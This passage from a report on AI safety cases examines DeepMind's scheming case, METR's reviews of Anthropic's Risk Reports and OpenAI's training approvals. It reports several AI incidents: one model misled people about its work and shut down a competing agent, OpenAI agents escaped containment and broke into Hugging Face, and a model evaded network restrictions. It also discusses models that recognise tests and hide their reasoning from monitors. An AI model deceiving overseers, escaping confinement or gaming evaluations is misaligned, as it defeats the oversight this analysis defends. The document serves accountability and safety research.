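### Was it a fair test?

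The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. They listed 14 purposes the case might have had, from justifying deployment to heading off regulation. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory, calls the relevant capability levels illustrative, and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* still used the word "exploratory" that November.

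But Google used the tests to draw conclusions about a released product. *Gemini 2.5* presents the tests alongside the evaluations that inform release decisions, and cites the model's limited situational awareness as evidence that the risk of severe harm was low. So the strict standard was reasonable for judging whether the case could support a release. The review does not show that DeepMind released the model because of a bad safety case.

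DeepMind has since given stealth and situational awareness a more formal place in its policy, with a "tracked capability level" for them in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. According to a commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, such levels concern harm that is significant but not severe, and reaching one triggers a risk assessment and mitigation. A safety case about whether a model has reached this level would have a clearer purpose than the 2025 one.

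The review is stronger evidence that DeepMind's case has faults than that Assurance 2.0 is a good way to find them. Bloomfield, who helped invent the method, co-wrote the review, and nobody reviewed the same case by another method. Many of the problems were clear from a first, unstructured reading, especially to the more experienced members of the team. The team never fully analysed some early doubts, including whether DeepMind had confused two kinds of argument. DeepMind called its case an inability argument but relied on human oversight, which belongs to a control argument.

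The reviewers' recommendations should make future reviews quicker. They want developers to state which decision a safety case supports, which version and setting it covers, which parts are weakest, and what would invalidate it. They also want developers to give trusted reviewers controlled access to confidential evidence. They recommend that reviewers assess the risks themselves before reading the developer's assessment, much as ONR's inspectors do. If this team had been in closer contact with the developer, it might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending months on the details.

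They also recommend listing the organisation, rather than named employees, as the author of a safety case, because people find it uncomfortable to criticise colleagues. This is sensible for the author, but the signatory should be a named person because an auditor must be able to question them.

### The objection from safety engineering

The third counter-case resembles an objection Feakins and colleagues made in March 2026, that a finished model should not be justified mainly by its test results. They did not review DeepMind's case, but they call work of this kind "alignment safety cases", after alignment researchers, who study how to make an AI's aims match people's.

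Safety engineers start by identifying hazards, or potential sources of harm. They try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce the risk from those that remain, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. They record this work in a hazard log from the start of development until the system is retired. To follow this practice for scheming, DeepMind would have had to ask before training whether any of its methods might reward deception, and record what it did about any that might.

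Feakins and colleagues also criticise a proposal by Hilton and colleagues, at Britain's AI Security Institute, to write separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining. They want a single case for the whole system, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They also reject the suggestion that evidence about an organisation's culture is relevant only to less capable systems. In their view, the more capable and opaque a system is, the more it needs a careful organisation around it.

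Their own example covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with weapons of mass destruction. It lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Developers cannot remove all dangerous knowledge from the training data, so they train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, then train it to reason about safety rules before answering. Training on human feedback can also make a model more inclined to flatter its users, a side effect the risk owner may accept.

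The example shows where evidence should go, but it cites published research on general methods, not results for a particular model. It does not show that anyone could complete the part on deceptive alignment. Feakins and colleagues also raise a problem they do not fully solve. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, and human extinction counts as infinitely severe, then even a tiny chance of extinction makes the risk infinite. They suggest the ALARP principle, but its test of whether further safety measures would be "grossly disproportionate" to the reduction in risk has no clear meaning when the harm has no limit.

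*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a fuller alternative from the same tradition. Habli is an author of both papers. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced case considers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the technical argument to the people and institutions around the system. A grounded case follows established safety practice, with rigour in proportion to the risk. The argument covers the whole system in its setting, not just the AI model.

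For Google's internal use, such a case might begin with an engineer's coding agent. It would set out which systems the agent can change, who approves the changes, and how quickly the company can reverse a bad one. It would cover accidents like CrowdStrike's from the start, whether or not the model could scheme. The drawback is the amount of work, because a general-purpose model can be used in many settings and each needs its own analysis.

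### What alignment researchers could answer

Alignment researchers could point out that they never expected inability arguments to last. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that early safety cases would probably rely on them, but that developers would need other arguments once models became capable of serious harm. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen possible arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

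They could also argue that a reviewer can learn less from development records about an AI model than about an aircraft engine. An engineer can calculate how a thicker turbine blade will behave, but nobody can yet work out from a training method whether the resulting model will scheme. A record of careful decisions therefore shows diligence but provides little evidence about the model's aims, and the safety argument has to rely more on final tests than it would in aviation. Feakins and colleagues partly concede this, because they expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI.

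Finally, an AI system, unlike an engine, might try to deceive the people testing it. Traditional hazard analysis offers little help with this problem, whereas alignment researchers study it directly. Feakins and colleagues themselves cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on a training method that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This result needs caution, because a model that had only become better at recognising tests would also appear to scheme less.

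These are good reasons for relying heavily on tests, but they do not explain why DeepMind's case left out so much that required no new research. DeepMind could have defined severe harm, named the teams that would use the model, and recorded who accepted each of its ten doubts and why.

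## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, regularly publishes Risk Reports, in which it assesses how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025. In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that one kind of risk from a model was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

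### A "strong argument" in place of safety levels

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. It grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. A model that reached a certain capability needed the safeguards of the matching level, so an auditor could at least compare the safeguards in place with a list written beforehand.

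Version 3 of the policy replaced this system in February 2026. In the latest version, 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names four kinds of dangerous capability and recommends what a developer should show for each:

| Capability | The developer should make a strong argument that |
|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the model or steal it |
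| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | The same holds for well-funded groups |
| Sabotage by a misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems | The AI will not make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research in key fields | State-backed users and malicious employees will not gain the means to cause a catastrophe, and the AI is unlikely to cause one by itself |

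Anthropic lists measures that a "strong" argument would probably require, such as safeguards that attackers cannot reliably get round, but it does not define "strong". It explains that nobody can yet specify which tests will show that a model has reached a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It also concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would eventually like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

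These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It does make some commitments that depend on its competitors. These are meant to keep it in line with the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. Anthropic also commits to requiring a strong argument, and delaying its work until it has one, if it has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The promise to delay lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

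In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a policy built on flexibility and a "strong argument", which the company can rewrite at any time, makes trust "the central principle". In an earlier post on the policy, he accused Anthropic of breaking promises that others had relied on, but gave it credit for announcing the change openly.

However, the old levels were less firm than they looked. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took judgements "more subjective than we would like". The company could also rewrite the old policy. But once someone had made the subjective judgement about capability, the old policy fixed the list of safeguards, whereas the new one leaves their adequacy to judgement too. Courts don't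 put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt" either, but a judge or jury with no stake in the outcome applies that standard, while Anthropic applies its standard to itself.

Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July and changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. It publishes every version with its date, so an auditor can tell which wording applied when the company made a given decision.

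### Who approves a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its specialists write a draft and ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. They share the decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create.

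An auditor can therefore identify who signed, but it is less clear what they authorised, because a Risk Report covers models that the company has already released. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a new public model that is significantly more capable. If a new internal model poses much greater risks, Anthropic has 30 days from recognising this to publish the analysis. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of safety targets, the Responsible Scaling Officer could "(and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before staff had finished checking a model for misalignment. The next Risk Report has to examine whether such decisions still look reasonable given new information.

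Anthropic must get an external review only if a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusion. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust decide whether these conditions hold. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an external review of any Risk Report, but it had not done so by August, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

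Some of the internal checks are stronger. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Haddon-Cave complained of audits that likewise checked procedures but not conclusions.

### The reviews of October 2025 and March 2026

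METR first reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic considered nine routes to a catastrophe, such as a model planting hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting the data used to train its successors. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low.

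METR mainly objected to the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Developers can read much of a model's reasoning because it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. METR replied that simple misaligned reasoning might be almost instinctive, so the model would not need to write it down. METR thought this was unlikely to lead to serious sabotage by a model as limited as Opus 4.

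METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It had to trust many of the answers, and acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer who was trying to game the review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one lists 9 and 3, largely because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. Readers therefore cannot see everything that was wrong with the original report.

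By March 2026 METR had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, with two main reservations. Anthropic had tested the model's behaviour mostly in artificial scenarios, and the model might have behaved well because it recognised them. Anthropic also had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities, apart from a small staff survey. METR rated itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

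METR dropped or downgraded some objections after Anthropic gave it further information in private. For example, an automatic scan had failed on 4% of the model's training tasks, but Anthropic told METR it had done a basic check of those by hand, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated how well the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in the other experiments. The review marks where private information changed METR's mind, so an auditor can see which ratings the public evidence alone may not support.

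### The May 2026 review

The next review dealt with a section of Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, the first under version 3 of the policy. An AI that could do the work of researchers might speed up the development of weapons, or of more powerful AI, faster than society could respond. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. Its argument had four steps:

1. Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
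2. It was therefore not close to automating AI research fully.
3. AI research serves as an early warning for other fields, so the model was not close to automating those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was therefore very low.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR criticised three of these steps. Anthropic gave no argument for the third. METR thought it was probably true but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of AI and human expert performance in several fields. METR lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate this. Under Assurance 2.0, Anthropic would have had to write the missing argument as a side-claim, and its absence would have been obvious.

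The fourth step leaves out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without having "fully automated" it. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results, while people only choose the direction.

The first step rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to show its limits.

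### What was wrong with the survey

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could take over the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45%.

Sixteen identical answers do not help with this. If every employee at one company thinks the chance is 1%, and every employee at another thinks it is 45%, both surveys produce the same result. The likelihood ratio between the two cases is therefore 1, so the result is not evidence for one over the other. Multiplying the 16 answers together would also be wrong, because all 16 people were judging the same event, not separate safeguards that would all have to fail. It would turn a chance of 49% into about 1 in 90,000. A chance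 just under one half is far from "very low" when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, although it had only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk, so it could correct misreadings that overstated the risk but not those that understated it.

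One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model had reached the threshold. It should have reported 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer. METR found the error because Anthropic had described the follow-up in private correspondence. Readers of the public report could not have noticed it.

METR also criticised the survey's wording. The title referred to the safety level at stake, and the opening told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached it. A heading above the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Employees may have understood which answer would be convenient. METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI contributes to their work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed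 them down.

METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and a record of how long each person had used the model. Better still, Anthropic could track measures that do not depend on opinion, such as how quickly its algorithms become more efficient. The first recommendation would have taken no extra effort, and it follows from the rule that in any safety case, a measurement used to support a claim of "very low" must distinguish very low from less than half.

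### Three ratings and three labels

METR rates each major claim separately on three questions. Adequacy of information concerns whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly and left out nothing that it could easily have supplied. Analytical rigour concerns whether the reasoning supports the claim and is honest about its own strength. Agreement concerns whether METR believes the claim, on evidence from the report or from anywhere else. The updated version of the May review gave these ratings:

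| Claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
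| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |
| Anthropic must write fuller reports if it becomes less confident about the model's limits | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |

METR agreed with the first and third claims but was uncertain about the second, the inference from the first to the third. It had its own reasons for accepting the conclusion and did not need Anthropic's. A single overall grade, or a statement that METR "agreed with the report", would have hidden this.

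METR also labels each objection by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not, in METR's view, affect the key conclusion. A critical issue probably would affect it. The updated review lists four significant issues, three minor ones and no critical ones.

Whether METR labels an issue critical depends partly on what it happens to know from other sources. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. The faults in the survey would have been the same. A review can therefore find no critical issues in a badly argued report about a harmless model. It would be clearer to give each objection two labels, one based on the developer's report alone and one based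 on everything the reviewer knows.

A rating of "sufficient" under adequacy of information can mislead in the same way. It means Anthropic described its evidence clearly, including how weak it was. METR still judged the evidence "inadequate to establish" the conclusion.

METR published two versions of the review. In the original, which covers the report as METR received it, METR treats the miscounted answer as a significant issue. The updated version leaves out that issue and one minor one, because METR expected Anthropic to correct them. METR advises people to read the original. An auditor can see what the developer first submitted and what it submitted after criticism, as with the amber ratings that ONR keeps on file.

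### Whether later evidence can rescue a sign-off

METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests had found limits to the model's abilities, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR also wrote in March that weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident in its judgement about sabotage.

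This evidence bears on whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous and whether Anthropic should have kept offering it in May. Anthropic could have written a new argument that included it. But the February approval has to be justified by what Anthropic knew or could have found out in February. Someone could run tests like METR's before a release, whereas the evidence from months of public use exists only because Anthropic released the model. If Anthropic's conclusion had been false, the public would have borne the consequences. A developer that counts on later experience to complete its case has in effect moved the burden of proof to its users.

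How much a quiet period counts as evidence also depends on the danger. Suppose a model able to automate a field of research would lead to a credible public report within a few months 80% of the time. Silence is then certain if the model lacks this ability and has a 20% chance if the model has it, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the claim that the model lacks it. Now suppose a model capable of secret sabotage would reveal itself within weeks only 10% of the time. The ratio is then about 1.1, so silence is almost no evidence that the model lacks this capability. METR's reliance on deployment was therefore more reasonable in May than in March.

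Later evidence can also count against a sign-off. Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons were off for 11 months on the platforms where it pays people to rate its models' answers, according to iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 vetted contractors held 133 million conversations there. A setting meant only for employees had switched off the filters and the logging, so no monitoring system recorded the problem. The February Risk Report had not considered these platforms a source of risk.

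Anthropic disclosed the failure in its next Risk Report, in August. It had used another Claude model to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 of them as suspicious, but Anthropic found no clear malicious use. Even so, the February report's account of the safeguards was wrong at the time. Anthropic rightly concluded that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely.

### How independent METR is

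METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation. It reviewed the February report under a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic remove sensitive information. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication. Anthropic used neither power, but an unused veto may still make a reviewer more cautious, and if Anthropic had used it, the public would not have learned what METR found. The agreement did let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if no result appeared.

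METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its reviews. AI companies do give it free access to their models, which it also uses in its own research and engineering (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), but free access is a much weaker tie than a consultant's fee. A bigger problem is that METR sees internal evidence only by invitation, whereas a British nuclear inspector works for the body that grants the licence. METR did use its access well. It read closely enough to find one missing survey answer, while QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod, signed off reports it had not read.

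Anthropic changed the terms in October 2026, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The update compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. It expects evaluators to hold no shares in the companies they assess. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture also work as evaluators, with less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors a month later.

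The reviews METR has published since then began under earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic still had a veto. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

A much deeper investigation followed in November. METR spent 11 weeks using internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than it ideally should (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

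Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. This is a serious reason. METR partly made up for the loss with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning that depends on the missing evidence. A second reviewer with the same access could check it without Anthropic having to publish anything more.

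### The August report and the research threshold

The August 2026 Risk Report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes the change to behaviour in controlled tests. For example, Mythos 5 had misled people about the quality of its work and shut down an AI agent that was competing with it for resources.

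The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight numbered claims, which makes it easier to audit than the February section on research. The third claim is that severe, undiscovered misalignment affecting the model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four separate reasons, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely".

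The combined strength of the four reasons depends on how much they overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" leaves a doubt of 20% and "somewhat unlikely" one of 35%. If the reasons are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula multiplies the doubts, which gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.5%. If they overlap completely, the doubt stays at 20%. Two of the four reasons draw on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and with models it deliberately trained to misbehave, so a blind spot common to its methods could make both wrong.

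Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review the report. According to iXBT, the model's review described the report as mostly candid but criticised one section for being more reassuring than the full record allowed, and criticised Anthropic for leaving out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. Such a review can help an auditor find omissions to follow up, but the auditor should give no weight to the model's approval, because a misaligned model would also have reason to approve a report that called it safe.

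In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted the August report's statement about risk but questioned part of the reasoning. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The policy sets the threshold at a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automation plausibly caused much of the increase. In its larger investigation, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. It also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which matters because the policy requires a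 comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much.

The range includes the threshold, so the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. Under the policy, a model reaches the threshold if Anthropic "determines" that it has, so an unclear result leaves the safeguards as they are. In a nuclear safety case, the operator would have to show that the plant was below the limit. In the same month, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold. Mowshowitz argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic could not say this with confidence after METR's findings. Anthropic's decision is partly defensible because METR's estimate included a newer internal model, although the two models are fairly close in ability. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold (quoted by Mowshowitz in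 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Later in November Anthropic activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If Anthropic accepts that a model has crossed the research threshold, it must send any heavily redacted Risk Report about that model to an external reviewer.

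### Evaluation awareness

Anthropic kept its misalignment risk rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. But the tests behind the rating have become harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic acknowledged this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that a pre-release version had considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

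METR had raised the problem in March, when it doubted that Anthropic's artificial scenarios would fool Opus 4.6. Anthropic had generated new scenarios for each run to keep the tests unpredictable, but METR expected the model to recognise these as artificial too. It asked for a deeper study of how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. In August, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its own report that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

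If the model behaved well in 1,000 scenarios but suspected a test in 960 of them, perhaps only the other 40 are informative. At 95% confidence, those 40 rule out only misbehaviour rates above about 7%, whereas all 1,000 would rule out rates above 0.3%. Even the 40 may be a poor sample, because the scenarios that look least like tests may also offer the least temptation to misbehave.

The 96% does not prove that this has happened. A model that considers the possibility of a test may not conclude that it is in one, or change its behaviour. It may also suspect tests in ordinary use. If it suspects a test nearly everywhere and behaves well whenever it does, its behaviour in the tests is a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. But if it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations and only 5% of real tasks, its behaviour in the tests is little guide to its behaviour in the other 95% of real tasks.

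Anthropic could look for the second figure by searching records of real use for the same suspicions. The search would find only suspicions the model wrote down, and METR had warned in its first review that a model may not need to write out a thought as simple as "this is a test".

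## OpenAI's approval of training runs

Anthropic writes its Risk Reports mostly about models it has already released. In September 2026 OpenAI began moving approval earlier, so that researchers would need a safety case before starting or continuing a major stage of training. Its approvers therefore have to judge an unfinished model. This partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers justify finished products and keep too little record of the safety decisions they make during development.

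OpenAI made the change after an accident. In July 2026, its AI agents were trying to complete a task when they got past the barriers meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### From release decisions to training decisions

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dealt mainly with release. OpenAI would not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. It required such safeguards during development as well only for models at the next level, "Critical". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, OpenAI's leaders could approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversaw their decisions. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach. But a check before release can't prevent harm that a model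 does during training or testing.

OpenAI first responded by pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the largest planned run stayed on hold while OpenAI gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. In effect, researchers now had to justify continuing. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI had also found on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and that it paused work on Astra until the model's surroundings were more secure.

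The company also set a rule that its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 20 September a research model in training, which was supposed to be offline, found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours (Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). The alarm was real, so staff appear to have missed the August deadline for pausing by a wide margin. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

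During that halt, on 28 September, OpenAI published its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model can advance through the stages of research, use by employees, and release to outsiders.

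The safety argument changes between these stages. During research, OpenAI is less sure of a model's aims and relies more on confinement and monitoring, which Clymer and colleagues would call a control argument. Employees may later give the model access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's good behaviour, so approval for research is not enough to justify letting staff use the model.

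### What the document contains and who can block a run

Under the September guidelines, the safety case covers three technical matters:

- Alignment training. Researchers and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws that would let a model earn rewards by cheating. They also track whether it recognises tests, and set thresholds that would block the run.
- Containment. Teams harden the test environment and the computers around it, then attack both repeatedly to find gaps.
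- Monitoring. A live system looks for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

A colleague who did not write the safety case then writes a dissent, which looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk. The training team has to reply. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* gives the fullest account of this procedure. Mowshowitz lists the dissents as "pre-mortems", exercises in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. The dissent resembles the opposing "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed, though an employee writes it. The dissent will be more useful if the writer's career does not depend on the run going ahead.

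The document next goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. Suppose each of these three would notice a fatal flaw half the time. At least one would notice it 87.5% of the time if they judged independently, but perhaps little more than 50% of the time if they all relied on the same summary.

The senior research leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in performance reviews. However, this may also give the leader a reason to describe an incident as minor. The same leader may be one of the approvers, although the other approvers' vetoes limit this conflict of interest. An auditor would need the names of the people who approved or refused each run, because job titles alone do not show who made a past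 decision.

OpenAI also wants researchers to keep tamper-proof records of what its agents did, for example in storage that allows no later changes. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that this would make it harder for misaligned agents to hide what they did, and would prevent accidental edits. It would make sense to store the approvals, dissents and vetoes the same way, so that nobody could later rewrite the reasons for a decision.

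If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate an approved run's safety case, such as a security hole, OpenAI should start a plan to pause all the affected runs. Researchers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for instance to generate training data or grade other models, so that they can undo its influence (IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). Board-level overseers should be able to read the safety cases, and auditors should have enough access to verify them.

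Mowshowitz thought the full list would be much better than OpenAI's practice at the time, but he did not think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted more people to hold a veto, including the board and technical staff. He also wanted the company to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for tactical reasons. This would be an improvement, because an investigator who hears only about successful escapes learns little about how often models try to escape.

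### Rules in force and rules proposed

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody predicted. Some of its rules are nevertheless already in use:

| Rule | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No live internet access during frontier training | In use since training resumed on 1 October |
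| An approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent | In use by November |
| A safety review before a model advances to the next stage | In use by November |
| Written dissents, individual vetoes and safety in performance reviews | Among the guidelines OpenAI was putting into practice in September |
| A framework that codifies the training guidelines | Promised in September |
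| A revised *Preparedness Framework* | Promised in August |
| Proof of adequate safeguards whenever any company's model is about to pass a set capability level | Proposed to the industry |

A system called Control Room enforces the rule about research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it checks that a job still has permission each time the job requests output from a model. Control Room can cut off further output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and if it fails, the models stop too. Automatic enforcement is better than a procedure that people can forget under pressure.

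The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system has decided to stop the job. In September the delay probably came mostly from making or carrying out that decision, so a faster shutdown mechanism would not have been enough. The monitoring system can now send the stop instruction itself, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This helps if the system has correctly detected a problem.

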